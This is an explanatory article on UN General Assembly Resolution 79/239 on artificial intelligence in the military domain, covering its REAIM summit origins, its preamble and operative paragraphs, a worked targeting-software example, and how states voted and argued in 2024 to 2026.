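# UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain

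## How military AI came before the General Assembly

Resolution 79/239 is the first UN General Assembly resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea led the work on it, and it passed on 24 December 2024 with 159 votes in favour, 2 against and 5 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. The Assembly used it to affirm that international law applies to AI in the military domain, encourage states to discuss the subject and ask the UN Secretary-General for a report. The resolution covers AI in weapons, other means of warfare and the systems that support military operations, but not civilian AI.

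A General Assembly resolution is a formal text from the UN body in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. On a subject like this, a resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding. Voting for or against 79/239 did not change a government's legal duties, because the treaties and customary law behind the text bind states however they vote. The Assembly has more power inside the UN, and here it asked the Secretary-General for a report and put the subject on the next year's agenda. It also decides by majority. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an overview from July 2026, contrasts this with bodies such as the UN Disarmament Commission, which work by consensus, so a single objector can block a text.

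Drafts on weapons begin in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, where every member state has a seat. Sponsors submit a text there in October and look for co-sponsors. The committee votes and reports to the full Assembly, whose own vote is what turns a draft into a resolution. Twenty-two states, including the United States, sponsored the draft of 16 October 2024. More than 60 delegations had joined by the committee's vote on 6 November, according to the United Nations record of that meeting. The 6 November vote was only the committee stage, although some accounts, including the Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*, give that day as the date of adoption.

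### Why the sponsors wanted a separate text

Until 2024, states' discussions of military AI at the UN were almost entirely about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), usually described as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. These talks began in 2013 and take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017.

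The CCW decides by consensus, and progress has been slow. The group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, reports that five years later the group still had no agreed definition of its subject. States disagreed about how to describe the human role in targeting and whether the definition should include the word "lethal". Russia and Türkiye held that talks on rules could not start without a definition. The group's mandate to draft elements of a possible instrument ran into 2026, and the treaty's review conference that November was to decide what should follow.

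Some governments had meanwhile turned to the Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly's first on LAWS, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In his July 2024 report, António Guterres presented those views and also called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN system now had a second forum for discussing LAWS, but the discussion was still limited to those weapons.

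Much military AI falls outside the definition of LAWS. Suppose that software sifts drone footage and intercepted calls and gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. The officer approves each strike, so the software does not attack anything by itself and is not a LAWS. An error in the list can still kill civilians if the officer has neither the time nor the means to check it. Such decision support systems help with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Palayer and Bruun date the wider policy debate about them to 2023 and point to reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. Logistics software is even further from the definition of LAWS.

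In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI, led by the United States, that left out military uses. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said she hoped the talks behind it would be a model for later ones on "responsible military use of AI autonomy". A Chinese resolution on AI also covered only civilian uses. The Security Council had held a meeting on AI in July 2023, and the Disarmament Commission was discussing emerging technologies in general, but neither gave states a regular forum for discussing AI in targeting support, intelligence or supply. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), notes that states discussed these uses in groups outside the UN.

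In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI. They also addressed the objection that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, already covers AI, and that seeking new norms draws effort away from applying it. They replied that someone still has to work out how the existing rules apply to the new systems, and that this work has to cover production and sale as well as use on the battlefield. Sweijs is not a neutral party, since he advised the secretariat of a commission that one of these initiatives set up. But the objection is stronger against writing new rules than against giving states a place to discuss the existing ones, and the resolution's sponsors were mostly asking for a place for discussion.

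### The REAIM summits

The resolution grew out of REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first summit followed from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The result covered more than autonomous weapons and was much less binding than a treaty.

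That summit met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host and some 2,000 people attending. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that endorsed REAIM's Call to Action (2023), while press reports gave 60 or more. The United States and China signed, but India, Brazil, South Africa and Austria did not. The signatories promised to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions in which militaries use AI, and they invited states to write national strategies and exchange lessons. They also acknowledged that a military that adopts AI late may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*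 reported that China recommended working through the UN.

The United States used the same occasion to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was more specific than the Call to Action, asking states, for example, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems such as weapons. Few governments joined at first. The United States then revised the text, dropping a passage on AI in nuclear command and control that some governments had read as legitimizing nuclear weapons, and by the end of 2024 the declaration had 58 endorsing states. Endorsing states met in Washington in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance (testing and safeguards), accountability and oversight. According to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), all of this stopped when the US administration changed at the start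 of 2025, within weeks of the Assembly's vote.

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. More than 90 states sent representatives, and 61 supported REAIM's twenty-paragraph Blueprint for Action (2024), according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Palayer and Bruun later counted 63. The United States endorsed the document. China took part but did not endorse it, and neither did India or Israel. The supporting states named weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as the uses they considered most in need of attention. They stated that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and called for human control over every action critical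 to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Global Commission on REAIM, the expert body that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague, published its report, *Responsible by Design*, between the second and third summits. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, presented it at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, according to HCSS, the Hague research institute that served as the commission's secretariat. The commission made five core recommendations. The next summit's document included two of them, on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the two texts and shows that the summit document left out the other three: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

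That next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, came months later than planned and drew less support. Waldersee (2026), in the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, writes that only 35 of the 85 states present signed REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) at the summit. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts attendance at about 80. By the middle of the year, 45 states had signed, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither the United States nor China was on the list, the first time that both were missing from a REAIM document. The text is the most practical of the three REAIM documents. It recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, testing against defined uses, audit trails, a responsible official in each government and crisis-communication arrangements between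 states.

The practical detail may have discouraged some states from signing. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also spoke of strained relations between Washington and its European allies. The UN track may also have drawn support away from the summits, though the RSIS commentary calls this explanation misleading because the same two governments sponsor both. Their sponsorship shows that they did not intend a rivalry, but a foreign ministry with two disarmament specialists might still stop staffing both. Harjani, who co-wrote the commentary, argued in July 2026 that the next host's most important task was to clarify what REAIM offers that the UN does not.

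Kenya plans to host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. There is no agreed text yet, and Harjani would prefer not to have one. He suggests working groups on specific issues, a standing forum for companies and more training through regional meetings.

### From the summit documents to the UN text

The clearest reason to take the issue to the UN was its wider membership. About 60 governments, less than a third of the Assembly, supported each of the first two summit documents, and the organisers had not invited Russia to either summit because of its invasion of Ukraine. In October 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, the Dutch delegation told the First Committee that it was "time to bring discussions about AI in the military domain to the UN" (Government of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C*). South Korea's delegate argued in the same committee that the next steps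 had to be inclusive and that the UN had a part in them.

The Dutch government describes the resolution as a result of the 2023 Call to Action. Its wording is closer to the Seoul Blueprint, and in places the sponsors hardly changed the phrasing. The resolution repeats the Blueprint's phrase "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force", with American spelling. Both texts also list the same dangers to stability (an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict) in a slightly different order. The resolution's key term, "responsible application", also comes from REAIM. According to Sweijs and Romansky, critics had complained that neither the Call to Action nor the US declaration defined responsible AI. The resolution gives the term a meaning, but it consists mostly of adjectives such as "human-centric" and "trustworthy", plus compliance with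 international law.

The resolution also adopts REAIM's scope. It covers AI in weapons and in systems that support military operations, from design to decommissioning. Unlike the Blueprint, it does not name decision support or cyber operations.

Companies and researchers have a smaller role in the resolution than in the REAIM documents, which address them directly and invite them to associate themselves with the text. The resolution treats them as partners for states' discussions, and the Secretary-General is to summarise governments' views but put theirs in an annex. The difference may be smaller than it looks. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states kept the decisions to themselves even in forums open to everyone, including REAIM.

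The resolution omits several of the firmer passages in the Seoul Blueprint, including the statement that responsibility can never pass to machines and the calls for personnel to be able to explain and trace what a system produces. It also omits the entire paragraph on weapons of mass destruction, which demanded human control over nuclear use. The likely reason is resistance from nuclear-armed states, none of which voted for a separate Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons in 2025, according to the RSIS commentary. But the United States had accepted the nuclear wording in Seoul, so the resistance cannot have been uniform.

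The resolution does not name the REAIM summits either. It acknowledges "national, regional, subregional and global efforts", although the Assembly did name the summits in its LAWS resolution of the same month, 79/62. The sponsors may have left the name out so that governments that had stayed away from the summits would not have to praise them. The omission did not stop Russia from objecting that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states.

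## What the resolution says and what it asks for

The Assembly adopted the sponsors' text without changing a word. The Netherlands and South Korea submitted draft L.43 on 15 October 2024. The printed draft, dated a day later, has the same eighteen preambular and nine operative paragraphs as the final resolution, in the same order. Only the header, the list of sponsors and the dates differ. The First Committee voted separately on thirteen paragraphs and kept them all, and its report mentions no revised version. Any bargaining over the wording must have happened before the sponsors submitted the draft, so the cautious phrases are not concessions made in committee.

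### The preamble

The preamble of a resolution gives the Assembly's reasons, and the numbered operative paragraphs set out the actions the Assembly takes. Several of the best-known phrases in 79/239 appear only in the preamble.

The resolution defines responsible application as a term that "includes" AI that is human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy and that militaries use in compliance with international law. The word "includes" leaves the list open, and the resolution does not define any of the adjectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to promote humanitarian law, welcomed "human-centric". Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, explains the approach as attention to the people whom AI may affect and emphasis on the duties of those who use it or order its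 use, though governments are free to read less into the word.

The preamble also sets the resolution's scope by listing eleven stages in the life cycle of military AI: "pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning". Because the list includes sale and procurement, it covers exporters and buyers as well as armies in the field. The same paragraph excludes AI in the civilian domain.

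The only benefits the Assembly names are humanitarian. It says AI may help armed forces comply with humanitarian law and protect civilians and civilian objects. The ICRC's examples include software that estimates civilian casualties before an attack or recognises the emblems of protected sites. The preamble does not mention speed, although the ICRC describes faster planning as one of the main military attractions of these systems.

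The list of risks is longer and includes an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of the technology to non-state actors. The Assembly adds, more tentatively, that biased datasets or algorithms could have consequences related to gender, race, age or social factors.

The resolution mentions human control only in its preamble, which recognises that states need safeguards, including the Seoul Blueprint's "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". A measure can "relate to" human judgment without guaranteeing any particular amount of it. For example, a training course for operators would qualify. The ICRC makes a stronger recommendation, that states must preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people's life and dignity at risk.

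The longest paragraph of the preamble is about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It calls the work of the Group of Governmental Experts "ongoing and valuable" and asks that the wider discussion of military AI complement that work, probably to reassure governments that did not want a second forum to displace the Group's talks in Geneva.

### The nine operative paragraphs

The verb at the start of each operative paragraph shows how firmly the Assembly is speaking and to whom.

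| Verb | Paragraph | Who is to act | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms | 1 | No one in particular | International law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI |
| Encourages | 2 | States | Address the opportunities and challenges, nationally and with others |
| Encourages | 3 | States | Continue to assess the effects on peace and security, including through multilateral dialogue |
| Encourages | 4 | UN Secretariat and other UN bodies | Share knowledge and raise awareness, with voluntary funding |
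| Encourages | 5 | States | Convene exchanges on responsible application, including within the UN, and involve companies, researchers and civil society |
| Resolves, calls upon | 6 | The Assembly, then states | Bridge the divides between countries; assist developing countries voluntarily |
| Requests | 7 | Secretary-General | Collect states' views and report on them |
| Requests | 8 | Secretary-General | Invite the views of organisations, researchers and industry |
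| Decides | 9 | The Assembly | Put the subject on the provisional agenda of the next session |

Paragraphs 2, 3 and 5 set no deadlines for states and do not require them to explain inaction. Paragraph 6 uses the strongest verb, as the Assembly "resolves" to bridge the divides between countries, but it calls only for an exchange of good practices "on a voluntary basis", with no fund and no target. Paragraph 4 encourages the UN's own staff to act but does not require it, and they can do so only if donors pay.

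Paragraphs 7 to 9 are firmer. Under the UN Charter the Secretary-General performs the functions that the Assembly entrusts to him, so a "request" to him is in practice an instruction. The Assembly also decides its own agenda. Paragraphs 7 and 8 are also the only ones covered by the cost statement that the Secretary-General submitted to the Assembly in November 2024. They required one additional document of about 50,000 words in six languages, at a cost of $161,100, of which the UN would recover $17,300 through its internal levy on staff pay. The planned budget for 2025 had no money for this, and the Secretariat could not identify other work to drop.

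### The report request

Under paragraph 7, the Secretary-General must ask member states and observer states what opportunities and challenges they think military AI poses for international peace and security. He must then submit a "substantive report" with three parts: a summary of those views, a catalogue of "existing and emerging normative proposals", and an annex containing the views themselves. A normative proposal is a suggested rule, principle or standard, whether binding or not. The Assembly did not ask him to rank the proposals or make recommendations. It wanted the report "for further discussion by States". The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the report would be a foundation for more detailed work, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

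The views were to have a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". A separate report had covered those weapons in July 2024, but submissions could still discuss them. The ICRC devoted a full section of its submission to autonomous weapons and argued that governments should include them in the wider debate on military AI, because otherwise gaps could open between the rules for autonomous weapons and those for other military AI.

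Paragraph 8 extends the invitation to international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The Secretary-General must include their views in the annex in their original language but does not have to summarise them, so a delegate who reads only the main report may never see what an AI company or a humanitarian organisation wrote.

The resolution sets one deadline, the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. The Secretariat therefore needed submissions early, and *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) gives the closing date as 11 April, less than four months after the vote. Afina and Persi Paoli work at UNIDIR, which wrote a briefing note to help governments prepare. They support such open calls but note that parts of the technical community never hear of them, that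 organisations in the Global South often lack the staff to respond, and that outsiders cannot tell how much a submission influenced the final report. The Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly is dated 5 June 2025, and UNODA also put late submissions online.

Paragraph 9 put the subject on the agenda of the General Assembly's eightieth session only. The sponsors needed another resolution, which became 80/58, to keep it on the agenda after that.

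### What "matters governed by it" leaves open

The resolution's one legal statement is in paragraph 1 and appears in nearly identical form at the top of the preamble. It says that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of the life cycle of military AI. This rules out the argument that AI is too new for existing law to cover, or that an attack escapes the law because a machine helped to plan it. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) explains the underlying idea as technological neutrality, under which the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is the same whatever tools an army uses. The article adds that neutrality alone does not settle how an army can comply when its system behaves unpredictably, or who is responsible when a machine-aided decision breaks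 the law.

The phrase "matters governed by it" is also close to a tautology, since it means roughly that the law applies where it applies. A lawyer who wants to know whether a rule of humanitarian law covers the labelling of training data in peacetime has to consult the rule itself, because the resolution does not contain the answer. The vagueness is useful because it lets governments with different views of the law's reach vote for the same sentence.

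India voted for the resolution but abstained on paragraph 1 and the matching paragraph in the preamble (India, 2024). It holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that human rights law creates no obligations for it there, with or without AI. India could have read the phrase "matters governed by it" in paragraph 1 as leaving that position intact, but it recorded its objection, and did so again with the successor text (India, 2025).

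Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, finds no significant opposition to the principle that the law applies, and locates the difficulties in applying it to particular systems. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to specify which obligations apply, how they apply and what compliance requires in practice. It also criticises the language of "responsibility" in documents such as those of the REAIM summits, arguing that it can obscure duties that states already have. The criticism applies only partly to the resolution. Paragraph 1 names the relevant bodies of law, but none of the nine paragraphs sets out what compliance requires.

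### A worked example: software that proposes targets

The software in the earlier example, which ranks buildings for an officer to strike, might come from a foreign supplier. The state buying it might have voted for the resolution and be a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks.

The resolution covers the purchase because its preamble lists sale and procurement, and paragraph 1 affirms that the law applies at that stage. The relevant law is Article 36 of the protocol, which requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The resolution does not mention these legal reviews or settle whether a program that only makes suggestions needs one. The ICRC says it does if the program is part of the process by which the army expects to use a weapon. Yang,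 writing about autonomous weapons, describes open disagreements over whether a review must cover the software, the training data and later versions, and whether a weapon fails if it conflicts with law other than humanitarian law. Buchan (2026) argues that a review, properly understood, can also show commanders how to use a complex system lawfully. On that view, the lawyers' findings should reach the officer who will work with the list.

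The preamble names evaluation and testing as stages but sets no standard for either. The ICRC wants developers to test the software under conditions that include realistic civilian behaviour and an enemy trying to deceive it. It also wants them to check for automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and to give users a record of what the tests did not cover. A state that follows this advice could share its experience with others under paragraph 6, but the resolution does not require the tests.

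If the army then uses the system, and it proposes 120 buildings in an eight-hour shift, an officer who has to approve or reject each one alone has four minutes per building. Humanitarian law requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military objective and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The resolution adds the phrase about human judgment in its preamble, but sets no minimum review time or maximum number of proposals. This time pressure is realistic. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype that the British army tried out in Estonia in 2025 and presented as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates time pressure by choosing such a system cannot use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions.

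Six months later the supplier sends an update that changes the ranking. The ICRC would require new tests and an updated legal review if the update alters what the system does. Paragraph 1 of the resolution still applies, because the resolution's life cycle includes "operation", but again it gives no procedure.

The resolution alone would not require this state to do anything differently. The state need not notify anyone of the purchase, publish test results or limit the pace of strikes. If it had never carried out a legal review where Article 36 requires one, it was breaking the law before December 2024 and still is. The change is mostly political. Because its government voted for paragraph 1, it will find it harder to argue that the law does not cover contractor-supplied software until someone fires a weapon.

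### A civilian model in military use

The case is harder if the software started out as a civilian product. A company might train a general-purpose language model for office work, and two years later an army might license it, connect it to its intelligence databases and use it to summarise reports and suggest targets. Human Rights Watch describes a similar case in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, in which US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

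The resolution excludes civilian AI but does not specify when a civilian model becomes a military one. On one reading, it covers a model only from the point when an army adapts it. This would exclude the company's original choices of data and design, even though they may cause later errors in military use. But the preamble refers to the whole life cycle of capabilities "applied in the military domain", beginning with pre-design. Read literally, that would include the original training of a model once an army uses it, even if the engineers had no military customer in mind.

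The narrower reading seems safer, since the broader one would remove most of the civilian exclusion for any model that an army might someday license. It also makes the army responsible, as the ICRC recommends, for running new tests and updating the legal review when it puts a product to a new use, whatever the product's history. The army may struggle to do this if the supplier treats its training data as a trade secret. Yang points to a related problem in the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. It is unclear whether AI software counts among the "parts and components" that the treaty covers, and a broad interpretation could also restrict buyers who want the software for peaceful purposes.

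## How states voted and the case each side makes

Between November 2024 and October 2026, states voted five times on the three versions of the Dutch and South Korean text, and at least 159 supported it each time.

| Text | Body | Date | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 | First Committee | 6 November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Resolution 79/239 | Plenary | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
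| Resolution 80/58 | First Committee | 6 November 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| Resolution 80/58 | Plenary | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Third text | First Committee | 30 October 2026 | 171 | – | – |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UN records, which sometimes differ from press accounts. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives 166 votes in favour at the 2025 committee stage, while the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives 163. The 2026 figure comes from an announcement by South Korea's foreign ministry, as reported in Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) on the Korean government's news site.

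In 2024, votes in favour fell from 165 in the committee to 159 in the plenary, apparently because fewer states voted. The committee vote drew 173 states, and the plenary vote on Christmas Eve drew 166. Opposing votes stayed at two and abstentions fell by one, so no sizeable group of supporters can have changed sides. In 2025, more states voted in the plenary than in the committee, and the four additional votes were all in favour.

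In the 2024 committee vote, Russia and North Korea opposed the text, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi also voted against, and Argentina joined the abstainers. Ethiopia switched to voting in favour, and Syria did not vote in the committee. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows the same states voting against and abstaining in the plenary. Since 173 states took part in each of the first two committee votes, the 171 votes in favour in 2026 mean that turnout rose, opposition shrank, or both.

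Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, and these votes show more precisely what a government dislikes. Russia, Iran and Israel asked for them in 2024, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings. The United States joined them in 2025. The committee voted on 14 paragraphs that year, one more than in 2024, and again kept them all. The opening paragraph on international law had the least support in 2024, with 141 votes in favour, none against and 14 abstentions.

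### The sponsors' case for a gradual start

Governments can also explain their position in a short statement before or after the voting, called an explanation of vote. A text's sponsors make their case when they introduce it. In November 2025 the Dutch delegate told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national policies. The Netherlands therefore proposed going step by step, and the delegate added, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

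This approach lets a government with no policy on military AI support a discussion without first deciding whether it wants a treaty, or how much human control it would accept as a rule. The government can also help answer those questions, which it could not do if a small group agreed on the rules first and then invited others to sign. The Dutch delegate said that consultations with individual states, with a core group from several regions and in open meetings had led to changes in the second text.

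The sponsorship list partly supports the claim that the resolution had broad backing. UNODA lists 65 sponsors for the 2024 text, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya. Brazil and Austria were among the original 22 sponsors, although neither had endorsed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit. But about 40 of the 65 were European states, so the sponsors were a less varied group than the states that voted.

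The two lead sponsors also described their purpose slightly differently. The Dutch delegate left the outcome open, while South Korea's delegate told the same meeting that states should "unite to establish principles" for responsible use. Principles need not be binding, but a government that suspects the sponsors of having a particular outcome in mind can cite that statement. South Korea also said governments wanted to continue, citing the open debate on AI it had convened in the Security Council in September 2025, in which about 80 states and observers took part.

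### Russia's objections to the terms and the forum

Russia does not oppose all UN discussion of military AI. It sent a detailed submission for the Secretary-General's report, and it wants states to examine how existing international law applies before they adopt new standards. In November 2025, its delegate complained that the sponsors had ignored this position and built the text around the Western concept of responsible use. The delegate said the concept's criteria, such as the demand that AI be human-centred and trustworthy, do not come from humanitarian law and are not generally agreed.

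This objection has some merit. Military lawyers know what it means to distinguish a civilian from a combatant, but "trustworthy" has no settled legal meaning, and the states that chose the word did so largely at summits to which Russia was not invited. The sponsors can answer that the 2024 definition applies only "for the purpose of this resolution" and includes compliance with international law, so it does not replace any legal test. That answer works for a single resolution, but it becomes weaker as the same vocabulary returns every year and governments start to treat it as agreed.

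Russia also objected to the forum. It argued that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion under its existing agenda item on new technologies, at no extra cost. It also argued that the rules for the proposed meeting in Geneva were too vague, and its delegate asked how the organisers would structure the discussion, what role observers would have, and who would approve the final report. Russia feared a repeat of the consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, where, in its account, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions.

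The argument about cost is weak, since the UN Secretariat estimated that the Geneva meeting would add $77,600 in expenses, mostly for interpretation and documents. The argument about the forum is more serious. Rules on military AI would have limited effect if the main military powers rejected them, and a consensus body at least keeps those powers involved, though it also gives each of them a veto. But the United States cast the only vote against the 2025 resolution on the Disarmament Commission's own report, which suggests that moving the subject there would not have brought all the major powers together either.

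Russia also objected to the balance of the text. Its delegate called it unacceptable to exaggerate the dangers of AI, and argued that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation. Such a system could save lives if, for example, it recognised a protected building more reliably than a tired soldier would. The sponsors acknowledged in 2024 that AI may help armies protect civilians, but they also listed miscalculation as a risk. Both claims can be true, because the same software may reduce one kind of error and introduce another.

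Russia considers it counterproductive to apply human rights law to military AI, and does not want companies, academics and campaign groups to have a role in the discussions. It abstained on the paragraph affirming that international law applies, but voted against others, including those on responsible application and the Geneva meeting. India supported the resolution but has its own reservation about human rights law, and added in 2025 that this law falls outside the First Committee's subject matter. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons supports the sponsors' legal position. The court found that the protection of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not cease in wartime, except where states may lawfully suspend particular provisions.

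Iran's doubts go further. Its delegate called it premature to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, is "fully applicable" to AI, and asked for a comprehensive study first, pointing to the long UN talks on information technology, in which states still disagree about how the law applies. Iran also insisted on every state's right to develop new technologies and warned against a monopoly by a few countries. The legal part of this argument is hard to accept, because an army remains bound by the rules on attacks whatever software it uses. The worry about monopoly is easier to understand in a state under export controls, and it explains why Iran thinks "responsible application" could become a reason for denying technology to others.

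Belarus abstained on the whole text and on every disputed paragraph. It complained that the sponsors had not defined their key concepts or separated conventional weapons from chemical and other kinds. It proposed leaving the subject to the Disarmament Commission and the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. But the Group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems, so software that recommends targets to an officer would be discussed only in the Commission, if at all.

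### The United States and national sovereignty

The United States changed its position more than any other state. It was one of the 22 original sponsors in October 2024, but 13 months later, under a new administration, it voted against a successor text with much of the same language. Its delegate told the committee that the United States would reject all UN efforts to "assert control over AI", and called any attempt to decide the technology's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would hold back innovation.

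This is wrong as a description of the resolution, which only makes recommendations to states. But the American delegate said the text "risks starting down" the path to centralized control, which is a prediction about later steps. The record gives that prediction some support. The Assembly asked for a report in the first year and a three-day meeting in the second, and the third text provides for what its sponsors call a structured dialogue. A government that never wants binding limits has a reason to object early, before others treat the process as established.

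The sponsors reply that each step needs a new vote and that no step so far includes a mandate to negotiate. A state that dislikes the direction can keep taking part and argue for another one. The Geneva meeting was open to every member state, including those that had voted against it. But the open endpoint also weakens the sponsors' position, because they would alienate the states that hope for a treaty if they promised Washington that the process will never lead to one.

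The United States also offered an alternative. Its delegate called the country the "gold standard" for military use of AI, claimed that its defence department had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, and welcomed cooperation outside the UN. A national policy can be more detailed than an Assembly resolution, and a military can enforce its own policy through its chain of command. But the offer would be more convincing with a working forum to support it. The working groups under the US political declaration had already stopped by then, and the United States later stayed out of the 2026 REAIM document as well.

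In the votes on individual paragraphs, the United States cast the only vote against the one on international law because it rejects the relevance of human rights law to the subject, although it had sponsored a paragraph with the same reference the year before. It also voted against the Geneva meeting. It abstained on the two disputed preamble passages about responsible application, while Russia and Iran voted against them. The United States had helped to spread that term, and its abstentions are consistent with its now objecting mainly to the UN's role.

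In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only states to vote against a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI (AP, 2026). Klare connects the American vote in the First Committee with President Trump's call for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and with the technology industry's complaints that even mild international controls would hold back its models. Neither the panel nor the industry's complaint is specifically about weapons, so changing the wording on military AI would probably not regain American support.

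Russia and the United States therefore vote together for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Moving the discussion to the Disarmament Commission would address one of Russia's main objections, but would keep the discussion inside the UN, where the United States does not want it. Both countries also voted against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, as did France and the United Kingdom, which were among the sponsors of the 2024 text on military AI.

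### China's support and its limits

China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2024, and in 2025 it voted in favour. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* does not list China among the states that explained their votes on the military AI text, and neither does the 2024 list, so its votes are the main evidence of its position. In 2025 China supported the paragraph on international law with its reference to human rights law, the passages on responsible application, and the meeting in Geneva with companies and campaigners present. Russia abstained or voted no on each of these points.

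The simplest explanation is that China prefers the UN as the forum. At the first REAIM summit it recommended working through the UN, and it did not endorse the documents from the second and third. At the UN it accepts the term "responsible application", which comes from the summits. But the content may also matter, because the Seoul document included a demand for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the Assembly's text omits. If so, China would be supporting a weaker text as well as a more inclusive forum.

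China also has an interest in the resolution's provisions on helping developing countries. In the committee's 2024 debate, the Chinese delegate complained, while discussing peaceful uses of technology, that export controls prevent poorer countries from catching up. The resolution's call to bridge the divides between countries is consistent with that complaint, although it does not mention export controls.

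China has voted for discussion of military AI as a whole, but it abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons that the Assembly adopted on the same day as resolution 80/58. The autonomous weapons resolution urged the parties to the CCW to complete the elements of a possible instrument, with a view to future negotiations. China's abstention suggests that it may be less willing to support a text that leads towards rules.

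### The case for stronger rules

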